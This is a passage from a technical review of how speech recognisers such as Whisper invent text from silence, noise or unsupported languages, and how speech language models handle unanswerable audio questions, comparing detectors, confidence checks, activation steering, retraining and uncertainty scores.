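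*SEAM* (Kovalev and Manocha, 2026) tested a system that distinguishes scripted from spontaneous speech in this way, using 720 interview clips that included both styles in clean and mixed recording conditions. Training added non-speech noise and avoided clips that crossed the join between two recordings, so that the system couldn't rely on clean sound or on the joins. Without these safeguards, AUROC rose from 92.9% to 95.6% on held-out speech from the training collections but fell from 89.9% to 73.2% on the interviews. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have favoured the system that did worse on the interviews. Every version had the same filtering and loudness adjustment, so standardising the audio in that way is not enough to remove the problem.

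The speakers should match as well. Recording bilingual speakers in a known and an unknown language on the same equipment would keep the voice and the microphone constant. The TidyLang organisers took a similar approach to matching languages. The speakers' accents would still need checking, since a detector might react to a non-native accent in one of the two languages. If no such speakers are available, each language needs many speakers from the same collection, none of whom appear in the training data.

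Researchers can also test a detector on the pauses between words, which still carry the sound of the room and the microphone. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) did this with five collections of clinical speech, covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria. Classifiers given only the silent parts often did as well as or better than those given the full recordings. If a detector of unknown languages has an AUROC well above 50% on pauses alone, differences between the recordings could account for much of its success on speech.

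## How can a speech recogniser tell that it should not transcribe?

When a speech recogniser receives rain or silence, it can return whole sentences that nobody spoke, whereas a language identifier returns one wrong label. Researchers usually call this invented text a hallucination. A recogniser should return an empty transcript for audio without speech, but OpenAI's Whisper seldom does so without help.

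### Why silence can produce sentences

Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of embeddings. Its decoder then generates the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a transcript y₁, …, yₙ is

p(y₁, …, yₙ | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) · p(y₂ | y₁, audio) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, audio)

Each factor depends on both the sound and the text so far. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. If the sound gives little evidence for any word, the earlier text largely determines the next one. The word "watching" is likely to follow "thanks for", whatever the recording contains. The decoder can avoid this only by ending the transcript before the first word.

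Whisper's training data probably made the problem worse. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of uncurated internet audio, in which silence, noise and music may have been paired with arbitrary text. Many of the invented phrases, such as subtitle credits, are typical of online videos.

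Recognisers that don't generate text in this way do much better. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recogniser outputs a piece of text or a "blank" for each slice of sound, independently of its earlier outputs. If every output is blank, the transcript is empty. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested a CTC recogniser on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 street sounds lasting up to four seconds. The recogniser produced text for 13.52% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper large-v3.

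Since the CTC recogniser also invented some text, the decoder can't be the only cause. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that a CTC recogniser and a recogniser of another type both depended heavily on the encoder's last block. Skipping that block changed the output for nearly every utterance, while skipping a middle block had little effect. They regard a failure at this stage as a precondition for invented text, but do not claim that it explains how such text arises in practice.

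### How often it happens

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech files, after removing music and any clip whose labels suggested a human voice. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Whisper produces similar stock phrases in other languages. *MOSEL* (2024) reports whole segments that Whisper transcribed as just the word for "thank you" in Czech or Lithuanian.

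Other studies of large-v3 report much higher rates, partly because they count differently. The 99.97% for UrbanSound8K includes any output. Aparin and colleagues got 96.0% on the same collection by counting only text that would pass Whisper's built-in check for speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, got 76.1%, apparently because they applied a stricter version of that check. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of faint background noise, or 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

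Clip length also matters. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 sounds to make clips of different lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. About 84% of the files in their main test came from AudioSet, whose clips typically last ten seconds, so the 40.3% rate may be lower than it would be for one-second or thirty-second clips. The kind of sound made less difference, with rates between 31% and 49% across six broad categories.

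Newer recognisers also produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's model, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of noise files and FunASR for 29.3%. The test set differs from the one used for Whisper, so these figures don't show that the newer systems are safer.

All these tests used audio with no speech in it. Recordings that people want transcribed cause far fewer failures. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where Whisper either produced words when a speech detector found no speech or repeated a token at least six times. Such clips made up 54.7% of AudioSet but 0.41% of GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and online videos already cut into stretches of speech.

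### Invented text in real interviews

In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper on 13,140 segments of interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). They found invented text in the transcripts of 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of these transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false website address. In one case, Whisper continued a remark about a boy and an umbrella with an account of him killing people.

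The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. The true rates were probably higher, since Koenecke and colleagues looked for text that changed between two runs and would have missed invented text that was the same in both.

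Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The 187 segments had failed in about 83% of the earlier runs, so chance cannot explain the drop. The team found no comparable invented text when it ran the same segments through recognisers from five other companies. However, it had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other systems. In a follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) call for audits better suited to recognisers that change so quickly.

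### Removing audio that contains no speech

A speech-activity detector is usually the first safeguard. It labels each short stretch of audio as speech or non-speech, and the system sends only the speech to the recogniser.

Barański and colleagues compared this with other remedies. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before or after the speech. They measured the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

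| Safeguard | WER, sounds before or after speech | WER, noise also over the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Removing repetitions and known invented phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, then removing repetitions and phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

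The choice of detector matters, and even a good one makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Silero was right about only 61% of clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. This may conflict with the table less than it seems to, because a detector that mistakes half a second of a barking dog for speech is marked wrong for the whole clip but still removes most of the noise.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which runs a speech detector before Whisper. The share of clips with invented text, averaged over three non-speech collections, fell from 47.2% to 5.2%. WhisperX did not reject any test recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and its WER on the clearer half fell from 4.1% to 2.7%. Audiobook readers speak clearly, so the result is little evidence of how often the detector would discard faint or impaired speech.

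### Checking the language first

A speech detector lets through speech in any language, so the next safeguard is a language identifier that passes on only speech in the languages the recogniser handles well. The identifier should come after the detector, because a closed-set identifier would label even a cough as one of its languages.

Whisper's decoder identifies the spoken language by predicting a language marker before the text. It has markers only for the languages Whisper supports, so a separate language identifier with wider coverage could detect unsupported languages that Whisper can't.

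The list of accepted languages should depend on measured accuracy, not on official support. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The median character error rate was 7.5%, but only 35 languages were below 15%, and Amharic, Khmer and Somali were above 140%.

Such a gate would also repeat the identifier's mistakes on accented speech. Wrongly blocking a customer who speaks a supported language may do more harm than sending the recogniser a few recordings in unsupported languages.

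Setting Whisper's language by hand isn't an adequate substitute. Koenecke and colleagues set it to English and still got some text in other languages. One Ukrainian passage accurately transcribed the speaker, but a Chinese passage was apparently invented and ended by thanking viewers for watching.

Recordings that mix languages need to be checked in shorter stretches. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, studied recognisers that transcribe individual speech sounds. When a recording switched language, the recognisers often replaced sounds that existed in only one of the languages with sounds from the other. Estimating the language again over two-second windows removed 36% of this interference in one recogniser and 58% in another. A language gate might also work better on short windows, although language identification is less reliable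 on short clips. Few studies have directly tested language gates in front of recognisers, so it is unclear how many bad transcripts they prevent.

### Whisper's confidence checks

Whisper also checks its own output. For each segment it computes p, the probability of a special no-speech marker, and l, the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript. By default it keeps the text if

p < 0.6 or l > −1.0

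An average log-probability of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Suppose a recording of an air conditioner gives p = 0.95, which strongly suggests no speech, but the decoder produces "thank you" with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The average log-probability is then −0.16, which is above −1.0, so Whisper keeps the text. The second condition measures how predictable the words are, and stock phrases are very predictable.

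This check let through 72.6% of the 26,963 non-speech clips from Aparin and colleagues with Whisper small, and 86.9% with large-v3. The no-speech probability was also often too low, so changing the rule for l would not fully fix the problem.

Lowering the threshold on p helps some versions of Whisper more than others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced invented text from 29.5% to 13.1% of clips with Whisper medium, while false rejections of speech rose only from 0.1% to 0.8%. With large-v3, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the average rate of invented text only from 47.2% to 46.0%.

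Another check detects repetition by measuring how much the text shrinks when compressed. If it shrinks too much, Whisper can try again, choosing tokens more randomly. Several of the studies here switched off that randomness to get repeatable results, so their rates may differ from a default installation's. Some installations lack the checks. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, software that companies use to run models for many users, provides no settings for Whisper's no-speech, log-probability or repetition thresholds.

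A developer can also search the finished transcript for phrases the recogniser is known to invent and delete them. But people really do say some of these phrases, so Barański and colleagues left common expressions off their list, including "thank you", the most frequent invention. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a similar list from one sound collection, but it reduced invented text on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A phrase list works best when added to a speech detector, as in the table above.

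### Using the model's internal activations

Confidence scores summarise only the final output, while the model's internal activations may contain more information. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to detect invented text, using human-annotated recordings of real speech. A classifier using Whisper's decoder activations did better than checks based on the text or on a large language model, and it needed no correct transcript for comparison. Combining it with text-based checks worked best.

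Aparin and colleagues went further and changed the activations to prevent the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. For large-v3, it turns 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, only 50 of them active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the sound. The method has five steps:

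1. Run Whisper on non-speech clips and record which ones produce text that passes the built-in check.
2. Convert the encoder's activations for each clip into features.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict from the features which clips will produce text, and select the features with the largest weights (25 for Whisper small and 10 for large-v3).
4. When transcribing a new recording, shift the selected features away from the values that predict invented text.
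5. Convert the features back into activations and continue as usual.

The shift in step 4 is

z′ⱼ = zⱼ + α · sⱼ · z̄ⱼ

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j and z̄ⱼ is its average strength. The sign sⱼ is −1 if the feature predicts invented text, +1 if it predicts an empty transcript, and 0 if it is not selected. With α = 5, the strength of a feature that predicts invented text and has an average strength of 0.2 falls by 1.0.

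| | Small, before | Small, after | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips with invented text | 72.6% | 14.1% | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| WER, LibriSpeech, clearer speech | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| WER, LibriSpeech, harder speech | 10.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| WER, English in FLEURS | 9.6% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Character error rate, Chinese in FLEURS | 22.0% | 79.0% | 9.3% | 59.9% |

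The large-v3 model made nearly twice as many errors as before on the harder English recordings, and its Chinese transcripts became almost useless, although Aparin and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on speech small. The 27.3% comes from changing two layers of the encoder. Changing only the last layer gave 29.0% and avoided most of the English loss, with a WER of 4.9% on the harder recordings.

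The higher error rate on Chinese is partly due to the autoencoder, which had probably not been trained on Chinese speech. Converting activations into features and back raised the error rate even when the features were left unchanged. A multilingual service would need an autoencoder trained on all its languages to use this method.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its activations for non-speech clips that produced text with those for clips that didn't, and found the few directions in which the two groups differed most. During transcription, they remove those directions from an activation h:

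h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Each row of B is one of the directions, and large-v3 has four. The same operation removed the accent direction from language embeddings. Here it raises the no-speech probability for non-speech audio, so the built-in check rejects more of that audio. To protect real speech, a second version applies the operation only if Whisper's original no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

That version reduced the average rate of invented text with large-v3 from 47.2% to 4.1% across three collections. It also rejected 2.9% of the clearer LibriSpeech recordings and 1.4% of the harder ones. WhisperX left slightly more invented text, 5.2%, but rejected no speech. In a set of 1,000 segments, 100 of them without speech, the projection would leave invented text in about 4 segments and discard about 26 segments of clear speech, while WhisperX would leave invented text in about 5 and discard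 no speech. On this evidence, a speech detector is the better choice for anyone who can run one.

### Retraining on audio without speech

Wang and colleagues switched off the large-v3 decoder's 20 attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) one at a time, then in combinations. Three heads seemed to account for most of the invented text, so they retrained only those three, on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way almost eliminated invented text, but the WER on real speech rose to 100%.

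The table compares the remedies for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, with the WER on the clearer LibriSpeech recordings.

| Remedy | Invented text, before | Invented text, after | WER, before | WER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, last layer | 96.0% | 30.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | 96.0% | 19.9% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Projection, second version | 76.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
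| Retraining three heads | 99.97% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The starting rates differ because the studies used different counting methods, so the final rates aren't strictly comparable. Retraining did the least harm to English, but its result may look slightly better than it should because Wang and colleagues also used UrbanSound8K to choose the three heads.

Tests on LibriSpeech can't show whether a retrained model still transcribes "thanks for watching" when someone really says it. Zolkepli tested this with synthetic speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words for only 9.3% of non-speech clips. However, it transcribed only 41.1% of phrases like "thanks for watching" when a synthetic voice spoke them, compared with 68.0% for the model it was based on.

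Zolkepli's remedy was to train on both non-speech audio with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Adding the spoken phrases reduced the number of words transcribed from voice-free audio in 31 of 33 pairs of training runs, and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8% for large-v3, but its WER on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1% and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

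That model still produced words for 47.8% of voice-free clips from real recordings, compared with 99.9% before. The starting figure is so high because Zolkepli collected the clips largely by looking for audio on which large-v3 failed. The drop is a real improvement on difficult cases, but these figures don't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

### Real speech in an unsupported language

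None of the remedies for silence is likely to stop a recogniser from transcribing speech in an unsupported language, because the audio does contain speech. There is much less evidence on what recognisers do with such speech, and most of it comes from languages they nominally support.

A recogniser given a language it was not trained on may transcribe it using the sounds or spelling of a language it knows. Omnilingual ASR, trained without German, spelled a German question phonetically. Yanuka and colleagues measured a related effect in two recognisers of speech sounds, using 43 languages that neither had been trained on. Each recogniser in effect treated a new language as one of its training languages and tended to lose the sounds that the training language lacked. For example, recordings in Teop, an Oceanic language, were transcribed with Thai sounds.

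Whisper may also write in the wrong language or alphabet. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) reports pilot tests in which it often mistook Uzbek, Swahili and even Danish for other languages or spelled them in non-standard ways. It sometimes wrote Amharic in Latin letters. The Amharic greeting "selam" has three characters in its own script, so a correct version in five Latin letters has an error rate of 167%. A rate above 140%, like those Zolkepli found, therefore doesn't prove that the text is unrelated to the speech. But Somali is normally written in Latin letters, so its rate needs another explanation.

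A speech recogniser can turn dialect into something close to a translation. In the examples in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), Whisper transcribes Swiss German speech as Standard German. Four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations also contained invented sentences. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about a beloved wife. The study found no pattern in these inventions and did not attribute them to the dialect.

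It is less clear whether confidence falls when Whisper does not support the language. Liang and colleagues measured the average probability that Whisper gave to its chosen tokens in 20 supported languages, whose training speech ranged from 21 hours for Basque to 13,344 hours for German. Confidence was generally lower for languages with less training speech. It might be lower still for a language with none, but the study left out languages with a WER above 60%, for which pilot tests had shown Whisper misidentifying the language. The study also set Whisper to the correct language, which is impossible for an unsupported one.

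Yanuka and colleagues found a reason not to rely on a recogniser's confidence about which language it is hearing. They ranked recordings in each unknown language by how strongly the recogniser's activations indicated the training language it had assigned. Recall of sounds missing from the assigned language was 5 to 6 percentage points lower in the most confident third of recordings than in the least confident third, while recall of shared sounds was slightly higher. This doesn't contradict the Whisper result, which concerns confidence in the words.

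A recogniser also can't decide whether to transcribe a clip by using a measure of how unfamiliar a whole collection is. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) compares the average activations of two collections of speech. This comparison can show that a service's recordings have changed, but it gives no score for a single clip.

A direct test would measure how well a recogniser's confidence separates clips in supported languages from clips in unsupported ones. The 32 languages withheld from some versions of Omnilingual ASR would suit this test, because researchers could give the same recordings to a version trained on those languages and a version that was not. Any difference in confidence then could not come from the speakers or microphones.

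## Can speech language models recognise when the audio does not support an answer?

A speech language model takes a recording and a question or instruction, and replies in text. In most models, an audio encoder turns the recording into embeddings, an adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model generates the answer one token at a time. Such a model can produce fluent text that the audio does not support, as Whisper does when it generates sentences from silence.

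It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a speech language model. Unlike a language identifier, it has no fixed list of classes, because it may have to transcribe a call, identify a bird or summarise a lecture. Its training data would help to settle the question, but developers rarely publish it. Even the supported languages can be unclear. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which studied text models, found that providers' documentation gave no complete list. It also points out that a model's claimed languages, the languages it can write and the languages in which it works reliably can differ sharply.

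Researchers therefore usually test abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the audio does not support an answer. A model might have three different reasons to abstain:

| Reason | Recording | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar audio | Speech in a language the model never learned | What is the caller complaining about? |
| Familiar audio that lacks the answer | A clear English talk about Martin Luther | Who printed his 1521 writings? |
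| A question that does not fit the audio | A doorbell | How many times does the cat meow? |

Only the first recording is OOD. Even a perfect OOD detector would accept the other two, because nothing is wrong with their audio. A model also doesn't always need to abstain when audio is unfamiliar, since it might count the speakers correctly without understanding their language. Most published tests cover the second and third cases.

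### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, mainly tested questions that do not fit the audio. They started with ordinary multiple-choice questions about animal sounds, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs, along with questions from MMAU, a broader audio benchmark. They then changed each question in one of three ways:

- **Absent answer.** The recording is of a dog, but the options are cat, bird, lion, frog and "none of the above".
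- **Incompatible options.** The question asks which instrument is playing, but the options are moods such as happy and sad, plus "none of the above".
- **Incompatible question.** The question asks what colour the barking dog is. This overlaps with the second case in the table, because the recording is clear but cannot contain the answer.

A model's score on the changed questions counts only those it answered correctly in their original form, so an inability to recognise the dog can't explain a wrong answer. The table shows the results for animal sounds.

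| Model | Original questions | Absent answer | Incompatible options | Incompatible question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% |

Most models did worst when the correct answer was missing from the options. Qwen2.5-Omni did no better than random guessing among five options, although it had correctly identified the same animals when the correct option was listed. Kuan and Lee call this a forced-choice bias, a tendency to pick one of the listed answers even when none is right.

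Every model improved when instructed to choose "none of the above" if no option was right. Prompting the models to reason step by step about whether the question was answerable raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on absent answers from 20.5% to 59.1% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 0.7% to 31.9%. Both prompts include a hint that the question may have no answer, which users' questions normally lack.

Part of the bias may come from the order of the options. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, noticed that the benchmark always puts the abstaining answer last, as option E. When they moved the correct answer through all the positions, Audio Flamingo 3 chose it 19.7% of the time at E and 54.5% of the time at A to D. The model's near-zero scores therefore probably understate how well it recognises unanswerable questions.

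### Open-ended questions with false premises

Open-ended questions have no "none of the above" option to prompt the model, so it has to notice for itself when the audio does not support an answer. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. Half are about the clip itself and contain a false premise, such as a cat in a recording of a doorbell. The other half ask for related facts, some of which cannot be determined from the recording, such as which microphone someone used. A language model, guided by human annotations, judged whether each response made unsupported claims.

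Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, made unsupported claims in 36.5% of its responses, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 36.1%. On questions with false premises about speech, however, the rates were 9.5% for Gemini and 37.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini's overall rate was high mainly because it made unsupported claims in response to 73.6% of the false-premise questions about music and 62.6% of those about other sounds. Its overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a voice assistant built on Gemini would handle speech.

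A model can also achieve a low rate by answering few questions. Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on about three-quarters of the factual questions about speech and other sounds. Abstaining is sensible when a question has no answer, but an assistant would be less useful if it abstained as often on answerable questions.

### Recordings that lack the answer

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tested the second case, in which the speech is clear English but does not contain the answer. They gave Qwen2-Audio two prompts, one with only the question and one that also instructed it to say so if the audio did not contain the information. For comparison, they built a cascade, in which Whisper transcribed the recording and a text model answered from the transcript.

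The first test had 100 questions about synthetic speech, 40 of them unanswerable. Without the instruction, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. For example, it named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's 1521 writings, although Gutenberg had died in 1468. The instruction cut the rate to 17.5%, but the model then refused to answer 61.7% of the answerable questions.

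They then ran a larger test with 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people. The results were very different.

| System and speech | Invented, no instruction | Invented, with instruction | Wrongly refused, no instruction | Wrongly refused, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, synthetic | 92.5% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 61.7% |
| Cascade, synthetic | 62.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
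| Qwen2-Audio, human | 94.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, human | 87.2% | 67.7% | 0.7% | 11.3% |

In the larger test, the instruction prevented far fewer of Qwen2-Audio's invented answers but almost never made the model refuse wrongly. To find out why, the team asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. With the instruction, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 78.6% of the unanswerable questions about synthetic speech and 72.2% of those about human speech. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the voice doesn't explain the change. The change probably comes from the questions, because people wrote the unanswerable ones in the larger test to look answerable, while a language model generated those in the first test.

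The voice mattered much more to the cascade, whose rate on these questions rose from 11.1% with synthetic speech to 65.9% with human speech. Whisper transcribed the human readers less accurately. For example, it turned "Monterey" into "Ontario". A developer who tested the cascade only on synthetic speech would have badly overestimated its ability to abstain.

Nesterenko and colleagues argue that the instruction makes a model abstain more on all questions, without helping it separate answerable from unanswerable ones. Their larger test doesn't fully support this. Qwen2-Audio abstained on about 30% of the unanswerable questions and less than 1% of the answerable ones, so it separated them to some extent, though it still answered most of the unanswerable ones.

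Silence is a more extreme example of audio that lacks the answer. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) replaced recordings with silence and asked models multiple-choice questions about them. Audio Flamingo 3 chose an answer every time. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 36% to 73% of the questions and Qwen3-Omni answered 17% to 39%. A written instruction to abstain reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to between 17% and 48%, but on one benchmark it also raised the rate of wrong refusals on clean audio from 14.4% to 33.4%.

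Mousavi and colleagues got better results by training a soft prompt, eight lists of numbers inserted between the audio and the question, while leaving the model unchanged. They trained the prompt to make the model give its usual answer for clean or moderately damaged recordings, and "cannot determine" for silence and extreme noise. Afterwards, the three models answered at most 6.7% of the questions about silence and wrongly refused at most 0.3% of those about clean audio. But the training had included silence and the same level of noise as the tests, so the results don't show that the prompt would help with a clear recording that omits a fact.

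### Reading the model's state before it answers

Nesterenko and colleagues also tried to predict invented answers from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input. They used a probe, a small model trained on these numbers:

1. Give Qwen2-Audio the recording and the question, and stop before it generates a word.
2. Take the hidden state h from one layer at the last position of the prompt.
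3. For training, let the model answer each question ten times, and calculate the share y of answers that are wrong. Any substantive answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.
4. Find weights w and a constant b that predict y from h by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its training questions. The trained probe needs only h, and a system could use its prediction to block an answer before generating it.

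On the 235 unanswerable questions, the best probe separated those the model would answer from those it would decline with an AUROC of 77.3%. The team kept questions about the same passage together when splitting the data into training and test sets, after a random split had given a misleading AUROC close to 100%.

The rival method was semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

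H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven are "dog" and three are "cat", it is 0.61. On the unanswerable questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 50.6%, which is no better than chance. For 92% of them, all ten samples had the same outcome, usually the same invented answer, so there was little disagreement to measure.

The probe's advantage is less certain than these two numbers suggest. The model would decline only 25 of the 235 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 86%. The team also tried 16 combinations of layer and position and reported the best, although several others reached 73% to 77%. More importantly, they did not test the probe on answerable questions, so it's unclear how many good answers it would block.

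Probes that used only the hidden states at the audio positions reached an AUROC of at most 57%, little better than chance. The useful information seems to lie in how the model combines the question with the recording. This fits the distinction between unfamiliar audio and audio that lacks the answer, and suggests that a distance score computed from the audio embedding alone would not detect these failures.

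### Comparing uncertainty scores

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compares three ways to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Token scores use the probabilities of the generated words. Sampling scores, such as semantic entropy, measure disagreement among repeated answers. In self-assessment, the model receives its own answer and judges whether the audio supports it, and the score is the probability of "true" relative to "false".

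On four general benchmarks, sampling and self-assessment usually beat token scores. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, for example, AUROC was 84% for semantic entropy, 82% for self-assessment and 69% for the better token score. On AQUA-Bench, the order depended on the model. Self-assessment was best with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 79%, but reached only 52% with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, compared with 75% for the better token score.

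Grace and Wang got a different ranking across four models and five benchmarks. The probability of the first token had an average AUROC of 74.0%, compared with 70.8% for ten-sample entropy, and needed no extra runs of the model. The two studies probably disagree because they used token probabilities differently. Kuan and colleagues summed or averaged them over whole sampled responses, which mixes doubt about the answer with variation in wording. Grace and Wang told the models to give the option letter first, so the first token was the answer. When the models answered without options, ten-sample semantic entropy and the entropy of the least certain token were almost equal, at 69.7% and 69.4%.

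Their results on AQUA-Bench show how unreliable self-assessment can be.

| Model | First token | Ten samples | Self-assessment of audio support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.5% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 51.0% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 73.0% | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 72.9% | 70.3% | 91.0% |

Self-assessment was the best of these scores for two models, but Phi-4-Multimodal scored 27.0%, meaning it usually rated its wrong answers as better supported than its right ones. Across all five benchmarks, self-assessment averaged about 60%. Developers would have to test it on the exact model they use before relying on it.

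Grace and Wang then removed the audio and kept the question and options. Average accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but the entropy across ten sampled answers rose only from about 0.54 to 0.67. An even split among four answers would give 1.39. The scores also became less useful for detecting wrong answers. The AUROC of first-token probability fell by about 11 points, to 63%, and the AUROC of self-assessment fell to 52%.

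Some confidence without audio is reasonable, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that a small music model answered 55.7% of four-option questions correctly with the music and 50.7% with silence. But if a microphone failed and the recording were empty, many answers would probably still pass a confidence threshold set on normal recordings, so a separate check for speech or sound would be safer.

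### Detecting invented text from attention maps

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, looked for signs that a model is inventing text as it transcribes speech. For each token the model generates, every attention head divides its attention between the recording and the earlier text. In some heads, attention moves steadily forward through the recording during a correct transcription. When the model invents text, attention in these heads may return to the beginning of the recording.

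The detector uses four measurements from each head. The first is the share of attention on the audio:

audio ratio = attention on audio / (attention on audio + attention on the words generated so far)

The other measurements are how similar the attention on the audio is from one token to the next, and how widely attention is spread over the audio and over the text prompt. Each measurement is averaged over the transcript, and a linear classifier combines the averages into a probability that the text is invented.

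Waldendorf and colleagues trained detectors on 40,000 clips of European Parliament speech to flag invented transcripts from Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. On new clips from the same source, Qwen2-Audio's detector flagged just under 4% of transcripts, close to the true rate of about 3%. About half of the flagged transcripts were invented, and the detector caught nearly 60% of all invented transcripts.

On telephone conversations, versions of the same detector flagged 67% to 79% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts as invented, although only about 21% were. They caught at least 95% of the invented transcripts, but roughly three out of four warnings were false. Perplexity, a simple score based on token probabilities, flagged 38% and was right more often. Voxtral's detector was less affected by the change to telephone speech, flagging 27% to 33% of transcripts when about 16% were invented.

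The true number of false warnings may be lower. An automatic rule, based on the word error rate and a measure of changed meaning, labelled transcripts as invented. On a sample of parliamentary speech, the rule found only 44% of the invented transcripts that human annotators had identified. If it missed a similar share on the telephone calls, some of the warnings counted as false were correct.

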